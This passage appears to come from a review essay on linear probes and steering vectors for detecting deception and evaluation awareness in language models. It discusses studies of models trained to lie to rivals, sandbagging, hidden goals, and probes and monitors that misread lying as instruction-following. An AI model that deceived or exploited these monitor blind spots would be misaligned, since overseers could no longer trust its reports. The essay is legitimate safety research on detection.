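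### From the default instruction to the target data

The table shows the accuracy of four ways of making a probe on the ten test sets.

| Probe | AUC |
|---|---|
| Default instruction | 0.689 on average |
| Best single instruction | 0.721 on average |
| Best instruction for each set, chosen afterward | 0.797 on average |
| Trained on answers from the same set | At least 0.993 on nine of ten |

The default result is far below the near-perfect scores that the same kind of probe reached in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. On deliberate underperformance, the default instruction scored 0.518 in Gemma. The model may be part of the reason, because Cooney and colleagues found that this kind of probe generally works better in more capable models. They measured a balanced accuracy of 0.77 in Gemma 2 9B, compared with a median of 0.84.

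The third row is too high because Natarajan and colleagues ran every taxonomy probe on each test set and reported the best one, and some of the winners will have been lucky. For a set of about 200 answers, the standard error of an AUC near 0.70 is roughly 0.036. If 16 probes were equally accurate and their errors were independent, the best would score on average about 0.06 above its true AUC. The errors were not independent, because the probes scored the same answers and often agreed. With a correlation of 0.8 between errors, the inflation would be about 0.03, which is still a large part of the 0.076 difference between the second and third rows.

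Chance may have especially affected the result for AI Liar, the fictional scenario. The paper lists 54 answers for this set, and the researchers set aside 50 to choose the single best instruction. If those 50 came from the 54, only four were left for the test, and the AUC could take only five values from 0 to 1.

Choosing an instruction on half of each set and testing it on the other half would remove this kind of luck, but would still require labeled examples of the deception in question. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* addresses this with synthetic data, and its results suggest that a developer who knows the type of deception in advance can pick a suitable instruction without such examples.

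The last row may be inflated for a different reason. A probe trained and tested on the same set can use any feature that distinguishes that set's lies from its honest answers. Some of the ten test sets come from Liars' Bench. In one Liars' Bench set, every lie is a denial that the model knows how to do something hazardous, so a probe could do well by recognizing statements of ignorance. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on that set with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Probes trained on half of the set scored 0.94 to 0.95 on the other half, while no probe trained on other data scored above 0.42. Moustafa and colleagues call such within-set results an "optimistic upper bound".

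Wrong labels make a near-perfect score harder to interpret. Cooney and colleagues had a model review another Liars' Bench set, Harm Pressure Choice, in which a model may give wrong answers to avoid helping with something harmful. For Llama 3.3 70B, the reviewing model's judgments differed from the labels on 34% of the answers labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled as honest. Natarajan and colleagues used the same set with Gemma's answers. If the labels on Gemma's answers are equally unreliable, a probe that reproduces them almost perfectly must be detecting something other than lying. However, their trained probe scored below 0.993 on one set, which may be this one.

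### A default probe that ranked honest answers as more deceptive

On MASK questions about well-known facts, the probe using the default instruction had an AUC of 0.374, meaning it usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. With about 200 answers, chance would rarely produce an AUC this far below 0.5.

Many of these questions give the model a role in which lying would benefit its employer. In one example about Boeing, the model has to choose between loyalty and the truth, and it answers truthfully. The default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on instructions to tell an overt lie classified it correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may classify truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe that tracks whether the model follows its instructions could also score below chance.

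The best instruction for this set tells the model to give "the more favorable or convenient answer", even if it is inaccurate, which describes a dishonest spokesperson well. It raised the AUC to 0.697, the largest improvement on any set. However, reversing the default probe's scores would have given 0.626, so the new probe was only 0.071 better at separating the two groups. The default probe did badly mainly because it tended to score honest responses as more deceptive than lies, and a developer without labeled lies would not have known to reverse it. Choosing an instruction for each set gives an average improvement of 0.108, but this falls to 0.084 without this set.

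### One trait or several

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception is several things and that no single probe will detect them all. They advise developers to decide which kinds of deception worry them most, make a probe for each and test it on examples of that kind. Their conclusion is the third of Campbell and Fiske's explanations for why measures disagree, that the trait is not a single thing.

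There is good evidence that the wording of the instruction affects a probe's accuracy. On every test set, at least one specialized instruction beat the default, though only by 0.001 on the Convincing Game, where the default already scored 0.984. Cooney and colleagues tested the default kind of probe on models that know the user's gender but deny knowing it. Its balanced accuracy was near chance even when the models were prompted rather than trained to do this, so the kind of lie seems to have caused the failure. Training a probe on many kinds of deception at once did not fix the problem. When Cooney and colleagues used Natarajan and colleagues' more varied instructions, median balanced accuracy on a broad set of prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

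It is less clear that the 16 types in the taxonomy are the right divisions. Scores from six of the probes (evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trickery and white lies) correlated with each other at 0.84 to 0.97, even though inventing a problem and avoiding a question are very different acts. Nine of the other ten probes formed two looser groups, and the probe for citing fake sources fit in neither. The seven control probes formed their own group, which is some evidence that the deception probes share something that instructions to joke or play a role do not produce.

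An instruction can also match a test set less closely than their names suggest. The concealment instruction worked best on deliberate underperformance, raising the AUC from 0.518 to 0.657, although it tells the model to conceal how it knows things or to omit context and does not mention hiding an ability.

Poor transfer between kinds of deception does not rule out a common direction either. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on lies told to agree with a user. But a single probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every kind, about as well as the best specialized probes. The model therefore had some directions that worked for one kind of lie and others that worked for all of them. Steering with the specialized directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering with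 the general direction made it slightly less accurate, which suggests that the specialized directions have more influence on what the model says.

The general probe had examples of every kind of lie in its training data, so its success doesn't show that it would detect a new kind. Specialized probes have the same limitation, since someone has to think of each kind of deception before writing an instruction for it.

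## When the labels cannot separate lying from following instructions

Suppose a model lies in every training example where someone told it to lie and is honest in all the others. The labels "the model lied" and "the model was told to lie" then match on every example, so the data can't show which one the developer meant. A probe trained on these labels can classify new examples of the same kind perfectly and still fail when the model lies without being told to. Dylan Jayabahu worked out the consequences in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, using a game simple enough to separate the possible labels.

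### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The game calls for the true bit if the user is an ally and the opposite bit if the user is a rival, which makes four kinds of trial:

| User | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
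| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A developer who wants a truth probe might train it on the ally trials, where the model has no reason to lie. But the last two columns are identical in those rows, so the probe could be measuring either the truth or the called-for answer. Its AUROCs for the two on rival trials must add up to 1:

1. The labels are equal on ally trials, so training on either one gives the same probe, and therefore the same scores on rival trials.
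2. The labels are opposites on rival trials, so every pair of trials that the scores rank correctly for one label, they rank wrongly for the other. (A tie counts as half for each.)

A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for the truth therefore has an AUROC of 0.9 for the called-for answer. The 0.1 could come from a probe that had measured the called-for answer all along, so a developer can't conclude from it alone that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The default probe in *One Probe Won’t Catch Them All* may have scored 0.374 on MASK for a similar reason, though Jayabahu did not test this.

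Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B on the game until it lied to every rival, then probed its activations at the last token of the prompt. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials across three training runs, so it detected the called-for answer almost perfectly. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 for the truth on the same activations.

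The ally-trained probe also scored between 0.000 and 0.056 in four other reward-trained models, and below 0.02 in two models that deceived rivals because they were instructed to. Coinciding labels do not always lead to such low scores. Two models learned to give every rival the same answer whatever the bit was. Their training labels were just as ambiguous, but the ally-trained probe happened to carry over correctly, scoring 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth.

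The change can also be sudden. In three training runs of Llama 3.1 8B, the final-layer AUROC for the truth stayed at 1.000 until the model was lying to more than 90% of rivals, then fell nearly to zero within a few checkpoints. A developer tracking this AUROC would have missed most of the growth in lying, then seen what looked like the model abruptly losing track of the truth. But a probe on the middle layers could still read the bit at every checkpoint, with an AUROC of at least 0.86.

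### Letter codes and the limits of the experiment

If the model answered with a digit, the next token would be the called-for answer, so a probe at the final layer could succeed by reading what the model was about to write. Jayabahu therefore had each prompt assign letters to the two values, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and changed the letters at random from trial to trial. The next letter then carries almost no information about the bit or the called-for answer. Only the rival trials, not the letter codes, separate the bit from the called-for answer.

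The probe trained on both kinds of trial had about 700 examples and the ally-trained probe had about 350, and Jayabahu did not compare them with equal amounts of data. Some of the improvement may come from the extra examples. But too little data would normally push an AUROC toward 0.5, so it is unlikely to explain the ally-trained probe's AUROC of 0.006.

A more serious limit is that the prompt states the bit, so a probe could score 1.000 by finding a leftover copy of it. In another version of the test, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, such as the lengths of two queues. The probe trained on both kinds of trial could read a stated bit by layer 4, but for an inferred bit it stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, which is good evidence against simple copying. However, the model in that test was following an instruction to deceive, and when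 the test was repeated, it lied on only 54.5% of rival trials. Three attempts to produce the same deception by reward training failed.

The model also may not use the bit, even if a probe can read it. Adding the better probe's direction to the reward-trained Gemma's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. That probe also requires labeled lies, which a developer may not have.

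### A new probe for each condition, or one fixed probe

Someone comparing prompts or checkpoints can either train a new probe for each or use the same one throughout. Jayabahu tried both on Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the weights fixed and using 15 versions of an instruction about rivals. These ranged from a request to consider whether revealing the value was wise to an order to lie every time.

When a new probe was trained on ally trials for each version, the AUROC for the truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained on one version and applied to the others, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. In the most extreme case, the new probe scored 0.080 and the single probe scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so the usual validation check did not reveal the problem.

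Differences in the model's behavior do not explain the spread in scores. Under two of the versions, the model lied to rivals almost equally often (80.3% and 80.5% of the time), yet the new probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. A developer who charted scores from refitted probes could not tell whether a change came from the model or the probe.

Keeping the probe fixed is also risky, because activations can change so that the old direction no longer works. When Jayabahu tested a probe trained on both speakers in the stated-bit game on the game with an inferred bit, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000. He recommends reporting scores from both the old and new probes. Using an old or new vector would have mattered little for Wu and Tang's shortcut vector, because recomputing it after training hardly changed it. A difference in means may be less likely to stop working than a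 trained probe, because it has only one solution for a given set of examples.

### The same problem in written prompts

Most written-prompt vectors come from data in which the trait and the instruction to show it appear together. How closely they coincide depends on how often the model obeys. If d₁ is the share of answers that are lies under the honest instruction and d₂ is the share under the deceptive one, and the two instructions appear equally often, then "told to lie" and "lied" agree on a share

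½ × [(1 − d₁) + d₂]

of the examples. In one of Jayabahu's tests, Llama 3.1 8B lied on 11.8% of rival trials when told to be honest and 68.8% when told to deceive. The labels agreed on 78.5% of the trials, leaving 21.5% that could separate them. Gemma 2 9B obeyed both instructions every time, so the labels agreed completely, and a million more examples like those would not have helped. If they had agreed on 99%, Jayabahu would have needed about 2,500 trials to get 25 informative ones.

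In the persona-vector recipe, a judge filters out answers that disobey the instruction. Those are the only answers that could have separated the trait from the instruction, so the two labels agree on every answer that remains.

Suppose that an instruction to lie shifts the average activation by t and that lying shifts it by l. Subtracting honest answers under the honest instruction from lies under the deceptive one gives

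(t + l) − 0 = t + l

and no amount of averaging will split the sum. Subtracting honest answers under the deceptive instruction from lies under that same instruction gives

(t + l) − t = l.

The second comparison needs a model that sometimes disobeys, and its disobedient answers may be unusual in other ways, such as containing a refusal. Vectors from unprompted behavior can also mix lying with disobedience. If every transcript begins with a request to be honest, every lie is also disobedient, so the vector could miss lies told on request.

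*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trains its probes on examples that contain no lies the model chose to tell. Jayabahu built a similar probe from inserted answers that stated no value. It identified the instruction with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.95 on new wordings and new games, even though the data contained nothing false.

He also tested whether probes trained on instructions could identify lies among Gemma's own answers. Gemma gave all of the test answers after being told to deceive a rival, and 238 were lies and 52 were truthful. The AUROC was 0.705 at layer 8 and 0.365 at the final layer. When he held different wordings out of training, the final-layer AUROC was 0.607 in one case and 0.080 in another. The probes learned something about the instructions, but it had no consistent relation to whether the model lied.

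### Characters with false beliefs

In 2026, several groups tested lie detectors on text where falsehood, role-play and obedience do not occur together as they usually do. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had three models answer 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as the ordinary assistant and once as a character who believes something false, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The prompts described the characters but did not tell the models what to answer. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted the one the model consistently gave as the ordinary assistant.

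In the first test, each answer stayed with the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. In the second, the researchers placed both answers after the character's prompt. For the third, they wrote arithmetic questions in which only the wrong answer followed the formatting instructions. If the instructions required square brackets, for example, the correct answer might be 13 in parentheses and the wrong one 11 in square brackets. The table shows AUROCs for telling correct answers from wrong ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

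| Probe trained on | Original prompts | Character's prompt for both | Wrong answer obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Short role-plays | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
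| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first and third probes fell below chance when the prompt no longer revealed the answer. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 when both answers were placed after the ordinary assistant's prompt, so the drop did not happen simply because the model was reading an answer it would not have written there.

In the last column, all the earlier probes shown rated obedient wrong answers as more honest than disobedient correct ones. Three of the four other probes that von Klinski and colleagues tried did the same. The fourth, made from the answers "Yes" and "No" to a question about being deceptive, scored 0.956 in that column but only 0.196 on the original prompts.

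The way researchers train instruction probes may contribute to this. A true sentence after an instruction to be dishonest disobeys that instruction, so the examples labeled "deceptive" are also the disobedient ones. Cutting off the end of the sentence hides some, but perhaps not all, of the disobedience. This can't be the whole explanation, because the lowest score came from a probe whose training data had the same prompt on both sides. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest the more general cause is that developers train models to be honest, so a lie usually breaks a rule.

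The training data for the paper's own probe, in the last row, also includes questions with orders such as "always answer No", and labels each answer by whether it is factually correct. In these examples the obedient answer is always false, so the perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. The rise from 0.885 to 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters. In Gemma 4 31B, the same addition raised the score from 0.215 to 0.988.

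Other confusions probably remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test with an AUROC of 0.990. It also passed tests of whether it was tracking a character's beliefs or the likelihood of an answer, but it scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

Larger and more varied data can help when it breaks up these coincidences. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, balanced between falsehoods and honest answers. Many contain an honest or deceptive answer followed by an honest or deceptive reply to a question about it, in all four combinations. When two models both denied having the same hidden goal and only one was lying, one of the probes told them apart with an AUC of 0.995. That probe is a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens, so the result does not show that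 a single vector could do the same.

### Sarcasm, recital and translation

Whether a probe should flag a false answer from a model playing a flat-earther depends on what the developer wants to detect. Von Klinski and colleagues count the answer as a lie because the user would receive the same false information whether or not the model meant to deceive. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count falsehoods that come from a character's limited knowledge as honest, because the model is not trying to fool anyone. A probe that perfectly detected false statements would therefore be right to flag the flat-earther's answer under the first definition but wrong under the second.

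Gupta and colleagues used two probes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, one trained on instructions and the other on role-play. They ran both on harmless answers by Llama 3.3 70B, all labeled honest. Some were sarcastic remarks or answers in a game of "wrong answers only". In the recital test, the model played an actor rehearsing a scene and had to deliver a line such as "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week."

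The role-play probe and the instruction probe both flagged between 87% and 100% of the answers for sarcasm, the wrong-answers game, counterfactual prompts and recital. They flagged fewer than 36% when the model translated or paraphrased someone else's deceptive line, or spoke as an alien new to Earth. Although both probes are labeled "deception", the role-play probe flagged 96% of the answers when the model spoke as a medieval peasant, and the instruction probe flagged 4%.

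The low rates may not mean that the probes can tell recited lines from lies. In the published example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so there was no falsehood to flag. The sample translation and paraphrase both include the model's own comments on its work, and averaging over those ordinary sentences would lower the score. The rates also depend on each probe's alarm threshold. An AUROC comparing recited lines with the same lines told as lies would show more directly whether the probes can separate them.

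### Being told about a test and believing it

Probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, have the same ambiguity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) computes a difference-in-means vector in each of six models from the last-token activations on 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair says that the model is talking to a real user, and the other says that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The labels record what the prompts say, and the study had no separate measure of what the model took its situation to be.

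At the best layer in each model, the vector separated MASK questions from real users' requests with an AUROC above 0.7, but at some other layers it scored below chance. When the researchers averaged over all prompt tokens in Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model, the middle layers scored about 0.3 on MASK. The threshold and direction came from other benchmarks, and the end of the scale that meant "test" differed between benchmarks.

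Heidari and colleagues then compared the vector's scores with the models' written reasoning. Each model wrote 3,000 answers to MASK questions, and an LLM judge graded the reasoning from 0 to 3 for signs that the model thought it was being evaluated. At least 93.9% of each model's answers received a 0. Across all models and layers, the correlation between the judge's grades and the vector's scores never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value.

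That number somewhat understates the agreement. If only 5% of answers have a grade above 0, even a vector that ranked all of them first would have a rank correlation of about 0.38. A comparison with random directions is more informative. The vector's best correlation beat the highest from ten random directions in only two of the six models. That is a demanding baseline, but the result leaves little evidence that the vector tracks the models' statements about being tested.

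Steering with the vector still raised the judge's average grade, by about 0.2 to 1.5 points in the three models with a clear pattern. As with the sycophancy vector, producing the behavior through steering was poor evidence that the vector could measure it.

The judge could also mistake following a role for awareness of a test. Under a looser rubric, it graded 57–67% of the post-trained Olmo models' answers above 0, compared with 3–6% under the original rubric. Most of the answers it now graded highly did not mention a test. In one of these, which it graded 98 out of 100, Qwen was playing a customer-service agent and reasoned that its instructions were to describe a breakdown as scheduled maintenance.

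Evidence from other experiments makes a reliance on wording more likely. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes a probe that labeled 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests after researchers rewrote them in a benchmark's format. Training on data in which format and purpose varied separately cut that rate to 7.2%. This is the same remedy as adding rival trials to Jayabahu's game.

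Changing only the wording of the prompts can reverse a conclusion about models. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) paired each of six ways of announcing a test with each of six ways of announcing ordinary use, using the same tasks for every pair. Vectors from the same wording on different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while vectors from different wordings averaged 0.37. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and apparent awareness of being tested was 0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 with another.

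Noël also estimated how reliably such scores rank the four models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a single wording, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test questions would raise it to only 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

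## One trait elicited in several formats

Noël's vectors changed considerably when only the wording that announced a test changed. Researchers can also change the whole format, eliciting the same trait through a description, a conversation or a story. A developer who makes a vector from one format needs to know whether its score will rise when the trait appears in another.

### An evil character in three formats

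Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried this for the trait "evil" in OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B. Both are base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no post-training, so the researchers gave them texts to continue:

- In the description format, the text portrays a character named Alex as wanting to cause harm. It then starts a sentence about a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbor's lost wallet.
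- In the dialogue format, the model reads short conversations in which Alex gives cruel advice, then a new conversation that stops just before Alex replies.
- In the narration format, the model reads example stories about malicious people, then continues a neutral opening as a story.

Each format also had a harmless version for the contrast. The descriptions state the character's intentions openly, while the dialogues and stories show them by example. These formats therefore differ more than two wordings of the same instruction do.

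In both models, vectors from any two formats had a cosine below 0.5. Filtering OLMo's texts with a different LLM judge changed the vectors little. Vectors from the same format had cosines of 0.93 to 0.99 across the two judges, compared with roughly 0.43 to 0.48 for vectors from different formats.

Sampling noise may explain part of the disagreement. In OLMo, 72% of the description pairs passed the judge's filter, but only 28% of the narration pairs and 14% of the dialogue pairs did. If each format started with 100 pairs, as in the main experiment, the dialogue vector came from about 14. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of noise by comparing vectors for the same concept made from separate sets of synthetic stories. Their cosine was 0.39 to 0.47 with 8 stories per side and 0.91 to 0.93 with 128. Both results fit a reliability of about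 n/(n + 10.6) for n examples per side, which would be 0.57 for dialogue, 0.73 for narration and 0.87 for description. With these values, Spearman's correction raises the cosines between formats to between 0.61 and 0.67. This is a rough estimate because the models and texts differ, but it suggests that the formats agree more closely than the raw cosines indicate.

Campbell and Fiske's test also requires the cosines between vectors for different traits in one format. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also made vectors for sycophantic, impolite and humorous characters, but they report no cosines between traits in their text. Cosines from other studies are a rough substitute. In *Persona Non Grata*, vectors for different Big Five traits, all made from sentence pairs, had average cosines of 0.08 to 0.22 in four models. For the favorable traits in Nghiem and colleagues' study, the average cosines were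 0.24 to 0.38. On these figures, two evil vectors from different formats are more similar than vectors for two different traits usually are, so the trait affects a vector's direction more than the format does.

That comparison probably makes the evil vectors look better than they should. The Big Five averages include negative cosines, because neuroticism tends to point away from conscientiousness and extraversion, and evil and impolite are likely to be closer to each other than most pairs of Big Five traits. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the evil and impolite vectors changed in parallel during OLMo's training and suggest that the two may be intertwined. Making the impolite vector in all three formats would show whether the test still works for this harder pair.

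Even if the cosines between traits are low, the format can distort a vector, because evil may be expressed differently in a conversation than in a story. GPT-4.1 classified the motives in the evil texts that OLMo wrote under steering, and harm as a means to an end was the most common with every vector. But the description vector produced more revenge for wounded pride, while the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of ideals and very little sadism. In Apertus, sadism was more prominent with the dialogue vector. The format therefore seems to affect which kind of evil a vector represents, and the effect differs between models.

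### Steering across formats

The table shows how much each vector raised the judge's evil score in Apertus, on a 100-point scale, for test prompts in each format.

| Vector made from | Description prompts | Dialogue prompts | Narration prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 25.9 | 14.5 | 14.8 |
| Dialogue | 12.7 | 18.6 | 5.3 |
| Narration | 23.0 | 11.1 | 21.3 |

When the formats match, the average effect is (25.9 + 18.6 + 21.3)/3 = 21.9 points. The other six combinations average 13.6. A strong vector or an easy set of prompts can't explain this gap of 8.4 points, because each vector and each set of prompts makes up a third of both averages.

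Individual answers had standard deviations of 17 to 32 points. Assuming each figure comes from ten continuations of each of 20 prompts, the standard error of the gap is about 1.3 points if all the answers are independent, and about 4.1 points if continuations of the same prompt are nearly identical. The gap is thus between two and six standard errors, which is reasonable evidence that matching the format helped in Apertus.

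The result did not repeat in OLMo, where matched formats averaged 11.9 points and unmatched ones 12.3. With the other judge, matched formats had a 4.9-point advantage, but nearly all of it came from the dialogue vector on dialogue prompts. All the vectors worked to some degree in every format, so steering alone would not have shown how much their directions differed.

Vectors from different stages of training showed the same pattern. The earliest usable OLMo vectors, from 0.22% of the way through the original training, had cosines of only about 0.3 with the final ones but could still steer the finished chat model. The steering depended on the direction, since on the base model real vectors had effects 3 to 10 times as large as those of random directions at the same strength.

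*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, by Braun and colleagues, compares vectors made with seven prompt formats for Llama 2 7B. The cosines between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet across 36 datasets about a chatbot's behavior and personality, the formats tended to succeed and fail at steering on the same datasets. Steering was more reliable for behaviors where the individual example pairs differed in similar directions. A successful steering test may therefore reveal more about how easy the behavior is to steer than about the format used to make the vector.

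### Different vectors with nearly equal effects

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behavior can never single out one correct steering vector. When a researcher adds a vector v to the activations at a small strength α, the model's output is approximately

output = original output + αJv

where the matrix J records how much each output changes when each number in the activation changes. Suppose that moving along some direction n has no effect on the output, so Jn = 0. Then J(v + n) = Jv, and the vectors v and v + n steer identically. If many such directions exist, so do many equally good steering vectors, and no amount of behavioral testing can separate them.

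They tested the idea in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits, including formality and truthfulness. For each trait, they used the same 50 prompt pairs to calculate two vectors, the difference in means and the main direction in which the activations varied. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. Yet when they steered with each vector and scored the outputs with trait classifiers, the average scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations.

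The mathematical argument is sound, but the experiment supports it less strongly than it appears to. A main direction of variation has no natural sign, since the calculation works equally well with the sign of every number reversed. Unless the researchers chose each sign to suit the trait, about half of these vectors should have steered the wrong way and given clearly different results from the difference in means. None did, which suggests that both kinds of vector had fairly small effects, since two vectors that barely change a trait will also look equivalent.

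Another of their tests suggests that the extra directions did affect the output. They added a random vector, perpendicular to the steering vector, and measured how far the model's scores for the next token moved. In Qwen, steering for formality moved the scores by 43.7 units, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 40.9. For truthfulness, the figures were 113.1 and 118.2. The trait classifiers probably missed changes unrelated to the trait, so equivalence as they measure it is much weaker than identical output.

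Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86% to 94% of the activation space has no effect on the output, based on how little activations varied along most directions across 200 prompts. But changing activations along a direction could have a large effect even if they rarely vary along it. The researchers acknowledge that they did not verify the link between variation and effect.

### Equal steering and unequal scores

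Two vectors could steer a model identically and still give different readings, because a reading measures where the model's activations already lie along a vector, not how adding that vector changes the output.

Suppose that an activation has two numbers and only the first affects the output. Adding v = (1, 0) or w = (1, 2) raises the first number by 1, so both vectors steer the model in exactly the same way. Now suppose that training moves the average activation from (3, 0) to (3, 4):

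| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Score on v | 3 | 3 |
| Score on w | 3 | 11 |

A developer using w would see the score nearly quadruple even though the model's output hasn't changed. In general, the scores of an activation h on the two vectors differ by h·(w − v), so the two scores change by nearly the same amount only if activations vary little along w − v. Activations can vary along a direction without affecting the output if, for example, that direction carries information about the text that later layers ignore.

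Researchers could test whether the three evil vectors give similar readings by scoring the same transcripts with all three and correlating the scores. The transcripts should include evil characters in all three formats, because a developer doesn't know in advance which format the trait will appear in.

### Prompting a persona and steering toward it

*Persona Non Grata* compares three ways of giving a model a personality: describing it in a system prompt, adding five harmless example exchanges to that prompt, and steering the model with the vectors from the paper's sentence pairs. The researchers compared the resulting activations in Llama 3.1 8B for three personas, one low in conscientiousness, one high in agreeableness and one high in neuroticism. The activations from the two kinds of prompting had cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.92. Between prompting and steering, the similarities were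 only 0.11 to 0.20 at the layers the researchers considered most important for safety.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that a vector from written sentences does not reproduce the state of a model told to adopt the trait. Both prompted versions contained the same system prompt, which helps explain their similarity. Steering also moved the activations three to five times as far as prompting did, and a large enough push lowers the cosine whatever its direction represents. For example, adding a perpendicular vector of length 40 to an activation of length 10 gives a result whose cosine with the original is only 0.24. The paper used four times its standard steering strength in some of its activation comparisons. A fairer test would subtract the unmodified activation from each version and calculate the cosine between the changes.

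The behavioral results are better evidence because the researchers matched the strength of the personas. They had a judge model rate the traits in answers to everyday questions and chose the steering strength whose ratings came closest to those of the prompted personas. The table shows how often Llama then gave unsafe answers to harmful requests.

| Persona | Prompted | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious and agreeable | 3.8% | 81.8% |
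| Manipulative, narcissistic and callous | 31.3% | 66.3% |
| Low in conscientiousness | 41.4% | 29.5% |

The persona that gave the fewest unsafe answers under prompting gave the most under steering. General disruption from steering may explain part of this, since the 24 steered personas gave unsafe answers 61.8% of the time on average. But disruption can't explain all of it, because the rate for the highly neurotic persona was only 8.7%. The effect also depended on the model. In Gemma 3 27B, the conscientious and agreeable persona gave unsafe answers at similar rates under prompting (12.3%) and steering (11.5%).

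In Llama, the conscientiousness vector was made from sentences about personality, not about refusing harmful requests, but it had a cosine of −0.13 to −0.22 with the direction for refusing requests. Steering toward conscientiousness therefore also pushed the model away from refusal. If safety training moved the model 10 units toward refusal and changed nothing else, a monitor using this vector would show the conscientiousness score falling by 1.3 to 2.2. A developer could mistake that for a decline in conscientiousness.

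### Choosing vectors for stability

If formats give different vectors, a developer could look for parts of the model that respond to a concept the same way in every format. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) did this in *Causality ≠ Invariance* for seven relations between words, such as antonyms and cause-and-effect. They presented each relation as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English.

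They built two kinds of vector by adding up the outputs of selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. For "function vectors", they chose the heads with the greatest effect on the model's answers. They measured this effect by copying each head's activity from normal prompts into prompts with scrambled examples and checking how far the correct answer recovered. For the other kind, they chose heads whose outputs were most similar when two prompts shared a relation, regardless of format. In each of the four models, the top five heads for the two kinds did not overlap.

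Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular across question types. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same question type had an average cosine of 0.90, even though they covered different relations. By Campbell and Fiske's standards, this is an extreme method effect. It arises partly because the function vectors were computed without the subtraction used for persona vectors, so they kept everything the prompts had in common. The format-stable vectors also kept some information about the format, since those from the same question type had an average cosine of 0.55.

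One steering test shows the difference. The prompt mixed antonym examples with English-to-French translations, then gave the word "salty". Without steering, the model assigned the English antonym "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows which words the antonym vectors from each format made more likely, and by how many percentage points.

| Vector made from | Function vector | Format-stable vector |
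|---|---|---|
| English questions | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French questions | Two French word beginnings, +31 and +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

Function vectors steered best when the formats matched. When the formats differed, they also brought in the language or layout of the original prompts. The format-stable vectors were more consistent but usually had smaller effects, and they had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation.

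A developer who tries several vectors and keeps the one that steers best could therefore be favoring vectors that depend on a format. For monitoring, it makes more sense to select for agreement across formats and then test on a format not used in the selection. Opiełka and colleagues did not hold out a format when they chose their heads, so some of the stability they found came from the selection itself. They also studied word relations, and a model may not represent honesty or sycophancy the way it represents antonyms.

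### Vectors from synthetic stories

Scherbakov and colleagues tried to avoid depending on one format by using many. They chose 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts relevant to AI safety, such as genuine goal pursuit and reward hacking. For each pair, two language models wrote 2,000 stories in five languages and ten genres, including dialogues, diaries, news reports and fables. Each story had a partner with the same setup but the opposite concept. Generating all the stories cost about $500, so a developer could afford to use the method to monitor hundreds of traits.

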